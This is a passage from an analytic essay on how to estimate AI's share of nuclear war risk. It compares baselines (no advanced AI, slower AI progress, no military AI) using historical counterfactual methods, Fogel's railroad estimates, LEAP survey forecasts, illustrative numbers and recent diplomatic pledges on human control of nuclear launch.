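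Part of this applies well to AI, because it gives another reason to fix only the baseline's starting point and let later events follow from it. Someone who assumes that Washington and Beijing would have the same disputes in 2040 with and without AI, simply because that seems the smaller change, is giving weight to the later resemblance that Lewis told us to ignore.

Lewis's account is less helpful for choosing the reason for AI's absence. It could easily count a world with a war over Taiwan as closer to ours than one where AI research reaches a technical dead end, although the war makes a much worse comparison. The war could start with one leader's decision, which takes only a small miracle. The dead end might require thousands of researchers in several countries to fail at something they would otherwise have managed. It would need no miracle if current methods do have a limit, but nobody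 knows whether they do.

The closest world also departs from ours as late as possible, perhaps just before AI crosses the threshold. By then, years of investment and fear of a rival's lead would have affected both worlds, so AI's share would leave out those effects. This doesn't refute Lewis, who was explaining what ordinary sentences mean, but an estimator needs a more specific baseline than "the closest world without AI."

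Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, makes the related complaint that knowing that events follow the laws of nature after a counterfactual change hardly helps a historian work out what those events would be.

Political scientists have a more practical rule, which is to change as few established facts as possible. Tetlock and Belkin, who edited *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), recommended this *minimal rewrite* of history. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, traces the idea to the sociologist Max Weber. In Lebow's example, to ask how the Cold War would have gone without Ronald Reagan, it is better to suppose that the bullet that hit Reagan in 1981 had lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ than to invent a story in which he lost the 1980 election.

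Zhao points out in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* that the rule is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which facts should change least. Zhao suggests it is still useful because it leads historians to focus on causes they can vary while most other things stay the same.

No small change to history would remove advanced AI. If one AI company had never existed, its competitors would probably have built similar systems. Robert Richards raised a similar objection to the historian Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013), which imagines science without Charles Darwin. Richards argued that Alfred Russel Wallace or some other naturalist would probably have arrived at much the same theory.

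Lebow distinguishes plausible counterfactuals from "miracle" counterfactuals, which violate our understanding of what could have happened. His examples of miracle counterfactuals include a world without nuclear weapons, because removing them would mean rewriting a century of science and politics. Smaller changes could have altered when they arrived. Likewise, a delay in AI seems plausible, but its permanent absence seems to be a miracle counterfactual.

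Lebow values miracles for what they help us analyse, whether or not they are realistic. For AI, the sensible compromise is to allow one miracle and change as little else as possible. An unexpected technical dead end fits best, since it removes advanced AI without first changing relations between the great powers.

### America without railroads

If a technology disappears, people will use something else. The best-known attempt to account for this concerns American railroads, which historians once thought were essential to the country's nineteenth-century growth.

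Fogel (1962) argued in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* that the shift of most freight from canals and rivers to railroads showed only that railroads were cheaper. If trains and boats were close substitutes, a tiny price difference would have been enough to move the traffic, and the country would have gained only that difference.

He therefore calculated what he called the *social saving*, the extra cost of carrying the same goods between the same places without railroads. If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. The result depended heavily on the substitute. As Leunig (2010) explains in *Social savings*, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income in 1890 if wagons had been the only alternative. With canals available, the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was about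 1%.

Fogel worked this out in more detail in his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. For farm goods travelling from the Midwest to the East and South, he compared rail and water rates, then added the hidden costs of water transport, such as lost cargo, slow journeys and frozen canals. Railroads saved at most $73 million on these shipments, or 0.6% of gross national product (GNP).

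Getting crops from the farm to the nearest big market was a larger problem, because hauling by wagon was expensive. Fogel assumed that farmers would abandon all land more than 40 miles from navigable water, at a cost of $154 million a year. Higher transport costs for the remaining farms came to $94 million. Including the cost for long-distance trade, the total was $321 million, or 2.7% of GNP.

He then asked what Americans would have built instead of railroads. Using detailed terrain maps, he planned the routes and gradients of 37 canals totaling 5,000 miles, and argued that they would have been worth building. They would have recovered 30% of the loss on local transport.

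Fogel's upper estimate for all freight, without the new canals, was 4.7% of GNP. In a later review, the economic historian Lance Davis restated the book's main conclusion in terms of time: without railroads, Americans would have reached the income level of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of the same year.

Critics disagreed about whether Fogel's estimate of the benefit was too high or too low. Peter McClelland objected that canals might have become congested and more expensive if they had carried the extra freight. James Boyd and Gary Walton argued that Fogel's method overstated the benefit, because people would have used less transport if it had cost more, and Fogel later accepted the point. Paul David thought the benefit could be ten times as large, since cheap transport lets other industries grow and cut their own costs. Leunig notes that David named no such industries, but suggests the Sears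 mail-order business as an example.

Jon Elster objected that the whole scenario was implausible. According to Zhao, Elster thought that Americans without railroads would have developed something that did the same job.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) later had better data and used changes in farmland prices to estimate the loss. Their paper, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, has the same title as Fogel's book. They found that Fogel's canals would have recovered only 13% of the loss, because railroads formed a much denser network than canals could.

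Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) found in *Growth Off the Rails* that American factories were producing less than was efficient, so anything that encouraged them to expand brought gains beyond the savings on freight. Fogel's method did not count these gains.

| Estimate for 1890 | World without railroads | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel, 1962 | Wagons only | More than a third of national income |
| Fogel, 1964 | Existing waterways, farm goods only | 2.7% of GNP |
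| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Existing waterways, farmland only | 3.4% of GNP |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Same US population | 5.5% of productivity |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Smaller population, because fewer people immigrate | 27% of productivity |

The rows measure somewhat different things, but the last two come from the same model and differ only in whether they assume that the people who came to America would still have come. A loss can also look small because it is expressed as a percentage of GNP. Donaldson and Hornbeck point out that losing all the farmland in the United States would have cost only 5.35% of GNP by this reckoning, so Fogel's 2.7% was half of the largest possible agricultural loss.

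### What would replace advanced AI

The equivalent of Fogel's canals here is whatever armed forces would develop if AI stopped improving. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or improve missile defence enough to make an opponent's deterrent ineffective. They add that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. The amount of danger that would remain without advanced AI varies by technology.

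Satellites, radars and underwater microphones can all improve without better AI, but interpreting what they record would be harder. Governments could hire more analysts and write more conventional software, though some of the data would probably go unexamined. If analysts took a day to find a submarine in the data, it would have moved by then.

Missile defence depends less on AI. Computers already guided interceptors during the Cold War, and the main obstacles are that interceptors are expensive and decoys are easy to add. Better AI might help to tell decoys from warheads, but better radar might too.

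AI's role in cyberattacks is probably the hardest to replace. States carried out sophisticated attacks before modern AI, such as the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. But those attacks took skilled people, who are scarce and take years to train, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of an AI system.

Suppose the risk in the expected world is again 10%, and that AI affects it only through these three technologies:

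| Capability | Risk added with AI | Risk added by substitutes without AI | AI's net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | 2 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Missile defence | 1 point | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Cyberattack | 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Total | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points |

If the effects are additive, AI's share is 40% without substitution and 20% with it. Assuming that armed forces without AI would not use substitutes is the same mistake as comparing railroads only with wagons.

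Substitutes could also be more dangerous than the AI they replace. A government that can't protect its missiles with better warning might build more of them or keep them ready to launch at shorter notice. If AI would speed up research on sensors and interceptors, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument implies, the baseline must include only substitutes that human researchers could develop by the same date.

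Elster's objection applies here too. If machine learning stopped improving, engineers would look for other routes to the same abilities. In a baseline without machine learning, they could succeed, and the result might be just as dangerous. For a question about what AI can do, a better baseline rules out every system above a certain test score, whatever method it uses.

### Arguments for and against this baseline

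The main argument for this baseline is that it includes every way AI could affect the risk of nuclear war. A narrower comparison might leave out AI's effects through trade, research and a government's fear of falling behind. The no-AI baseline counts AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

A baseline without advanced AI also helps compare AI with other causes of nuclear war, provided the estimator removes each of them as completely as AI. Lebow warns that the choice of counterfactual can determine the verdict in advance. For example, he thinks a German victory in the First World War would almost certainly have meant no Hitler and no Holocaust, so the Allied victory, which most accounts treat as a good thing, was a disaster for Polish Jews.

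As with health risks that have no remedy, the size of AI's effect is worth knowing, despite the objection that nobody can choose a world without advanced AI. Fogel's estimate of the railroad's effect on the American economy in 1890 challenged a common belief about why the country had grown rich, even though nobody could have undone the railroad's invention. The no-AI baseline is therefore useful to a foundation dividing its grants, but not to a minister who wants to know what a particular law would achieve.

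The more serious objection is that nobody can estimate the risk in such a distant world with much confidence. Historians have had decades and extensive archives to study the Cold War, and they still disagree about whether nuclear weapons prevented a war between the superpowers. John Mueller argued that memories of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the status quo would have kept the peace even without them. The risk in a 2045 without advanced AI is harder to assess because there are no records of that world to consult.

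People's judgements also depend on how much detail they are given. Lebow describes an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban Missile Crisis had been. Some experts also received three points at which events could have gone differently, and others received those points with arguments for why each was plausible. The more of this material the experts received, the less inevitable they judged the outcome to be.

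Estimates of AI's share could easily suffer from the same effect. Forecasters can describe many ways AI might lead to nuclear war, but they may describe the world without AI in a single sentence. They would then probably underestimate the baseline risk and overestimate AI's share. Describing both worlds in equal detail, including the substitutes for AI, should reduce this bias.

If AI stops improving in January 2027 in the baseline, then by the end of 2030 the baseline will differ from the expected world by only four years of AI progress, and most of the leaders, weapons and disputes will probably be the same in both worlds. By 2100 almost everything could be different. An estimate for 2030 or 2035 can therefore be reasonably specific, but an estimate for the whole century should be a wide range.

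## Comparing with a world where AI progress is slower

The permanent absence of advanced AI is extremely unlikely, but a slowdown is plausible. Chips could run short, investors could lose patience, or governments could intervene. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems.

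A baseline with slower AI progress measures how much of the nuclear war risk comes from the speed of that progress. This is a narrower question than how much of the risk comes from AI itself, because the baseline world still gets advanced AI eventually.

### Later arrival and gentler pace

"Slower" can mean that AI arrives later, or that it advances more gradually once it arrives. Suppose that in the expected world, AI goes from the level of a good human analyst to a level no human can match during 2030 and 2031. If every laboratory stopped work for 20 years and then resumed at the same speed, this change would happen in 2050 and 2051, and governments would have just as little time to react. If the laboratories instead worked at a fifth of the speed from 2030, the change would still begin that year but would take ten years, and armed forces could get used to each generation of systems before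 the next one came.

People who talk about "slowing AI down" often don't say which of these they mean. The choice greatly affects AI's share of the risk, especially when the end date is far away.

### State risk and transition risk

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk. *State risk* accumulates for as long as some condition lasts. For example, every extra year of keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch brings another chance of a mistake. *Transition risk* comes from passing through a change and ends when the change is over. Bostrom called it step risk and compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

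AI could add to both state risk and transition risk. Unreliable warning software creates state risk for as long as armed forces use it. The fear that a rival is about to pull far ahead creates mostly transition risk, because eventually the rival either has the lead or doesn't. Slower AI progress would postpone transition risk but wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this affects AI's share. It uses *hazards*, which measure how fast risk builds up and, unlike probabilities, can simply be added together. The probability of at least one war is 1 − e^(−total hazard), so a total hazard of 0.04 means a probability of about 3.9%.

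Suppose the background hazard of nuclear war is 0.0006 a year from the start of 2027, with or without AI. In the expected world, advanced AI arrives at the start of 2030 and adds a total hazard of 0.03, spread evenly over ten years. The total hazard by the start of 2045 is then 18 × 0.0006 + 0.03 = 0.0408, which gives a probability of 4.0%. If AI arrives in 2050 instead, the total by 2045 is 18 × 0.0006 = 0.0108, or a probability of 1.1%. AI's share of the risk is therefore 73%.

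By the start of 2100, both worlds have been through the transition. Each has a total hazard of 73 × 0.0006 + 0.03 = 0.0738, which implies a 7.1% chance of nuclear war, so AI's share of the risk over that period is zero.

For a gentler pace, suppose AI arrives in 2030 but the transition takes 20 years, and that the slower change halves the one-off hazard to 0.015:

| World | Risk to 2045 | Share | Risk to 2100 | Share |
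|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected world: arrival in 2030, ten-year transition | 4.0% | – | 7.1% | – |
| Baseline: arrival in 2050, ten-year transition | 1.1% | 73% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Baseline: arrival in 2030, gentler 20-year transition | 2.2% | 45% | 5.7% | 20% |

The delay looks much better than the gentler pace up to 2045, but useless up to 2100. Both results are valid. A delay that saves nobody by 2100 still gives people 20 safer years, and the example assumes that they don't use those years to prepare. If they negotiated a treaty in that time that halved the one-off hazard, the share up to 2100 would be 20% for the delay too.

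The figure for the gentler pace assumes that halving the speed of AI progress cuts the yearly hazard to a quarter, from 0.003 to 0.00075. Because the transition lasts twice as long, this halves the total hazard. If the yearly hazard fell only by half, the total would be 20 × 0.0015 = 0.03, as before, and the gentler pace would make no difference by 2100. A gentler pace therefore helps only if the yearly hazard falls by a larger proportion than the speed does. That is plausible if accidents happen mainly when institutions fall behind, but nobody has measured it.

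### What the LEAP survey found

The closest thing to evidence about pace comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same panel about AI. In the ninth wave, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause and of one "directly caused by AI". A global catastrophe here means one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

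They also answered under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. As summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI in the slow scenario is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' forecasts without a scenario:

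| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | not in the summary | 10% | 15% |
| Share of the 2100 total that experts put down to AI | about 30% | not in the summary | 67% |

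Rapid progress multiplies the median estimate of the risk of AI-related catastrophe by about 12 up to 2030, but only by five up to 2050 or 2100. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a tenth of humanity would die, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

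The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One expert might have imagined slow progress until then and rapid progress in the 2030s, while another might have imagined slow progress for the rest of the century. The survey results therefore can't be used to distinguish a delay in AI progress from a lasting slowdown.

It's also unclear how slow the slow scenario is. When the Forecasting Research Institute first published its scenarios, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that even the slowest one described something close to human-level AI by 2030. A year later, that scenario might instead be too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had done better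 but still expected too little. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes the systems of 2026 as already highly autonomous and better than experts in some fields. AI may now have to get worse to be merely a capable assistant in 2030. A world where that happens can still serve as a baseline for an attributable share, but not for the avoidable risk.

The answers also don't show how likely each scenario is. The first LEAP report gave figures that looked like probabilities, but they were the panel's guesses about how many of its own members would later pick each scenario. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers complained. An estimator who had probabilities for the scenarios could use them to average the forecasts and check the result against the forecast made without a scenario.

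The institute now asks AI models similar questions. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was 0.47% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. The forecasts rose by a factor of 1.42 on the assumption of faster AI progress over the next six months, at the top quarter of each model's own range. That is a big increase for half a year of somewhat faster progress. But like the LEAP figures, the higher forecasts are conditional, so they also reflect whatever else fast progress would reveal about the world.

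### Why 67% isn't the attributable share

The 67% and 30% in the table are *assigned* shares. To get one, a forecaster sorts possible catastrophes by cause and works out what fraction to assign to AI. The attributable share compares the total risk in two worlds, so it doesn't require sorting by cause.

Sorting catastrophes by cause is hardest for the wars that matter here. Suppose China fires nuclear missiles at American data centres to stop the United States from gaining a decisive lead in AI. No AI system has killed anybody, so a strict reading of "directly caused by AI" would count the deaths as nuclear. But the war might never have happened if AI had advanced more slowly. When forecasters at Samotsvety (2024) listed possible catastrophes, they noted that they weren't sure whether wars caused by AI belonged under AI. The LEAP experts were also split. Those who gave AI a high share argued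 that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a low share treated the other routes as separate dangers. Two experts could therefore give different shares while agreeing about everything that might happen.

An assigned share also misses the catastrophes that AI prevents. With the rapid-progress total at 15%, of which 10 points are assigned to AI, the attributable share still depends on the slow-progress total:

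- If the slow-progress total is 5%, the attributable share is 1 − (5 ÷ 15) = 67%, the same as the assigned share.
- If it is 3%, because speed also causes wars that experts sorted into other piles, the share is 80%.
- If it is 9%, because rapid AI progress would have prevented some pandemics, the share is 40%.

This comparison therefore needs the slow-progress total, which the institute's summary leaves out but which can be roughly estimated. If 2% is about 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. The same calculation for rapid progress gives 10 ÷ 0.67, or 15%, which matches the published figure. With a slow-progress total of 7%, the attributable share would be just over half when compared with rapid progress, and about 30% when compared with the 10% that experts gave without a scenario, which is closer to the expected world.

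These results are shaky, because medians don't subtract or divide properly. Here are three imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Total, slow progress | Total, rapid progress | Difference | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 9% | 8 points | 89% |
| Ben | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 17% |
| Carla | 10% | 11% | 1 point | 9% |
| Median | 5% | 9% | 1 point | 17% |

Subtracting the medians of the two totals gives a difference of 4 points, although two of the three respondents think the difference is 1 point and none thinks it is 4. Calculating the share from the same medians gives 44%, while the median of the respondents' individual shares is 17%. The institute avoided this error for its assigned shares by calculating each respondent's ratio before taking the median. Anyone with the individual answers could do the same for the attributable share, as long as each respondent had given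 a total for both scenarios.

Even a perfect calculation from LEAP wouldn't give AI's share of nuclear war risk, because the survey's outcome also includes engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. Many experts probably had these in mind when they thought about rapid progress. The outcome also excludes any nuclear war that kills less than a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. LEAP does support the more modest claim that experts think the speed of AI progress matters a great deal for catastrophes in general.

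### Why speed might cause a war

The usual starting point is James Fearon's 1995 argument that, because war is destructive, there should always be some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational governments might still fight for three reasons: they can't trust each other to keep the deal, they have secrets about their strength and a motive to bluff, or they are fighting over something they can't divide. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt applies this list to a period of very fast AI progress and thinks the speed makes the first two problems worse.

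Another made-up example shows the trouble with trust. Two rival states could agree on a treaty that both can enforce, but it would take five years to set up. Suppose what is at stake is worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The state that is falling behind has a 50% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it. If fast AI progress cuts that chance to 20% over the five years, the best treaty it can then hope for gives it 20 + 10 = 30, because the other state would rather fight than concede more. It therefore fights now. If slower AI progress cuts its chance only to 40%, it can hope for up to 40 + 10 = 50 from a treaty, so waiting is better.

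In this simple model, the weaker state attacks only if the balance of power shifts, before the treaty takes effect, by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Slower AI progress makes that shift smaller. But the model also gives good reason to doubt that nuclear-armed states would attack over such a shift at all. If each side would lose more in a nuclear war than everything at stake, no shift in power is big enough to make attacking worthwhile. The attacker would have to believe that it could disarm its opponent, or that the war would stay small.

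In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the main dangers of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They think such a war is particularly likely if the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. In a later paper with Matthew Rendall, they are more doubtful, pointing out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible, and that it's hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. Some analysts also think spying would soon let rivals catch up.

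However, a government can risk nuclear war without choosing to start one. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a precedent, and think a similar crisis would be most likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. The dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories makes this worse, since an AI race would give the United States and China another reason not to back down.

Speed also affects the second item on Fearon's list, private information. When weapons change every few months, intelligence about a rival's forces soon becomes worthless, and each side has more information that the other lacks. Cotton-Barratt worries that a state with a secret advantage may be unable to give a small demonstration of it, because the opponent would learn from it and respond.

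Leaders in a fast-moving period could also simply make mistakes, because they would have no similar experience to learn from. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who imagined the Cuban crisis squeezed into 31 hours, also describe a world in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in which technology advances at its normal rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis and thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course. But they don't conclude that faster progress would be worse overall.

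Cotton-Barratt suggests that someone who knew nothing about the details might think AI equally likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war tenfold or raise it tenfold. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the two possibilities are 0.01% and 1%, which average about 0.5%, five times the starting point. So being unsure whether a large effect will raise or lower the risk is already a reason to expect a higher risk, at least for someone who thinks in multiples.

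### Why faster progress might be safer

"Racing toward clarity", a chapter by political scientist Sarah Kreps in a 2025 RAND volume, discusses how faster AGI development could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite it, along with other work, for the idea that AGI might be less subject than people to emotion and cognitive limits, so fewer conflicts would start from misperception. If so, slower AI progress would mean more years in which people handle crises without AGI's help.

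This is an argument about state risk. In the earlier example with a background hazard of 0.0006 a year, suppose that better warning and advice reduce the hazard to 0.0002 after the ten-year transition. The probability of nuclear war by 2100 is then 4.9% with arrival in 2030 and 5.6% with arrival in 2050, because the world spends 20 more years at the higher background hazard. The share is −16% because the delay makes nuclear war more likely.

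The middle of the transition could be the most dangerous part, and slower progress would make it last longer. For some time, neither side may know what the other's AI can do or whether its own submarines are still safe. In a faster transition, both would find out sooner. This is the main reason to doubt that the yearly hazard would fall to a quarter in the slower baseline, though the argument about preventive war could also be right, since the two may apply to different years.

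Much also depends on whether the protective uses of AI arrive as early as the dangerous ones. Cotton-Barratt expects risk to increase before AI tools for inspecting arms or mediating agreements are good enough for governments to trust. He would speed up those tools in particular, which a general acceleration of AI wouldn't do.

Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help, though he finds it hard to name actions that would produce one. He thinks a temporary pause could backfire by making the period after it more explosive. For example, chip factories might keep running during the pause, leaving laboratories with far more computing power when it ended. Suppose a five-year pause moves AI's arrival from 2030 to 2035 but raises the one-off hazard from 0.03 to 0.045. In the original example, with a constant background hazard, the risk to 2100 would rise from 7.1% to 8.5%, so AI's share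 measured against the world with the pause would be −19%. A well-timed pause could still help if leaders used it to reach a common understanding of the danger.

### Who slows down

The examples so far treat the world as one laboratory with one speed. In practice the gap between states may matter more for nuclear war than the average pace, and a slowdown can widen the gap or narrow it. These made-up figures assume an expected-world risk of 10%:

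| Who slows down | What happens to the gap | Baseline risk | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading state only | It narrows | 9% | 10% |
| The second state only | It widens | 11% | −10% |
| The second state, because the leader obstructs it | It widens, and the second state knows why | 12% | −20% |
| Both, with inspections | It stays about the same | 7% | 30% |
| Both on paper, but one continues in secret | Nobody is sure | 11% | −10% |

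AI progress worldwide is slower in every row, yet the share ranges from −20% to 30%. The third row deserves attention because a racing state, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, avoids anything that might slow its own AI development and also tries to slow everyone else's. It might withhold chips or commit sabotage, and the target could see either as preparation for domination.

The first row is the most disputed. Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with scores for two states. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. On this view, a state that slows down alone gives its rival the lead.

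The two authors reject the scores. A state that races puts itself in more danger, including of being attacked, so being the only one to race may be worth less than 4. They also argue that each state's choice affects the other's. Racing might make sense against an opponent that was certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible, and racing would help push the opponent to race too.

Whether one state's slowdown stays unilateral depends partly on how determined its rival is to race. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American slowdown might make Chinese development much less urgent too, and the scenario in the first row would start to resemble the one in the fourth. If they are wrong, China would catch up and might overtake the United States, and for some years each side could think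 it was ahead, which is one of the situations in which Fearon expects wars.

An estimator who writes "slower AI" in the specification should therefore also say whose AI is slower, by how much, and whether the others know. An American official can bring about the scenario in the first row with a domestic law and the one in the third with export controls, but the fourth requires the Chinese government's consent.

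## Comparing with a world where AI is kept out of military use

The baseline can be a world where AI develops as fast as forecasters expect but armed forces don't use it. Daniel chose this baseline in the opening example and got a share of 10%. Governments can act on this comparison more easily than on a comparison with a world without advanced AI, because they decide what their own armed forces use.

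However, "keeping AI out of military use" can mean at least three different restrictions, and people often run them together:

- No AI launch authority: only people can decide to use nuclear weapons, but AI may do everything else.
- No AI in nuclear command: AI also plays no part in warning, nuclear planning, communications or advice to nuclear commanders.
- No military AI: armed forces use no AI at all, in conventional or nuclear roles.

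With made-up figures and an expected-world risk of 10%, they might compare like this:

| Restriction | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves | Baseline risk | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI launch authority | A machine launches by mistake, or a state uses automatic launch to make threats | People launch because AI has misled or rushed them | 9.9% | 1% |
| No AI in nuclear command | AI also misreads warning data or suggests dangerous nuclear options | Conventional forces use AI to attack nuclear forces or the networks they depend on | 9.5% | 5% |
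| No military AI | AI also speeds up conventional war and helps it spread to nuclear forces | Civilian AI still affects what leaders believe and how strong states are | 9% | 10% |

AI's share rises from row to row only because the example assumes that each extra restriction removes more danger than protection.

The restrictions also need more detailed definitions than their names provide. A rule against AI launch authority has to specify whether a launch is still a human decision if an officer has 30 seconds to cancel it. It should also specify whether it covers non-AI software, which the Soviet Perimeter system relied on. Keeping AI out of nuclear command is difficult because nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites and communications. A ban on all military AI would also affect army hospitals and supply depots. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but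 Humans Might* (2026), support roles make up over 90% of military jobs.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

Most official promises concern launch authority. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, that have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, write that Russia, one of the seven, has made no such pledge. The disagreement may be about what counts as a pledge, since the seven states haven't signed a common text.

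In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that Donald Trump was not known to have rescinded this understanding. The United States and its allies also promote a voluntary declaration on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* says the declaration recommends a human "in the loop" for all nuclear decision-making. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution isn't binding, and several nuclear-armed states voted against it.

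The United States and China discussed AI again at two summits in autumn 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, but nothing on human control of weapons. It also said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

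After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). A week after the interview, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

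If Bessent described it correctly, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it also covers conventional weapons. But it only requires a person to take part in the decision. A general who glanced at an AI-generated target list for ten seconds and approved it would comply. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the "human in the loop" principle, which still has no agreed definitions or means of holding states to it.

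### What armed forces already use

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon is giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. In Iran, it used AI mainly to support intelligence analysis and planning. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack.

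Other writers disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. The Arms Control Association editorial says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to conventional and nuclear command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the uses of AI already appearing across the nuclear enterprise. The AI Frontiers commentary, by contrast, argues that armed forces aren't spending money on AI for nuclear decisions. It cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which was for such a project.

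Much of this disagreement is about words. A program that summarises intelligence for a nuclear commander doesn't make nuclear decisions, but a ban on AI in nuclear command would remove it. In late 2026, armed forces apparently give AI no authority to launch nuclear weapons, use some AI in and around nuclear command, and use a lot of it elsewhere.

### Why existing restraint makes the share small

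A baseline can only remove uses of AI that the expected world contains. If states are going to keep AI away from launch decisions anyway, a world that forbids AI launch authority is almost identical to the expected world, so AI's estimated share of nuclear war risk is close to zero.

To see how the 1% in the first row of the table could arise, suppose the risk of nuclear war by 2045 is 9.9% if no state gives AI launch authority and 19.9% if some state does, and there is a 1% chance that some state will. The expected-world risk is then 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 19.9 = 10%. AI's share is 1 − (9.9 ÷ 10) = 1%, even though automating launch would about double the risk.

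If the chance of automation rose to 20% while the danger of automated launch stayed the same, the expected-world risk would be 0.8 × 9.9 + 0.2 × 19.9 = 11.9%, and the share would be 17%.

Comparing the expected world with one in which the pledges of human control collapse shows how much the pledges reduce the risk. If their collapse made automation certain, the risk would rise from 10% to 19.9%. The 1% doesn't measure this effect, so an official who saw it might wrongly conclude that the pledges are unimportant and could safely lapse.

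The AI Frontiers commentary argues that no government will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because that is the most important decision it could ever face, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to do so than elected ones. It also argues that AI is making nuclear war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to respond. Someone who accepts both arguments should give AI a share of nuclear war risk near zero when the baseline has no AI launch authority, and possibly a large one when the baseline has no military AI.

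### The temptation to automate threats

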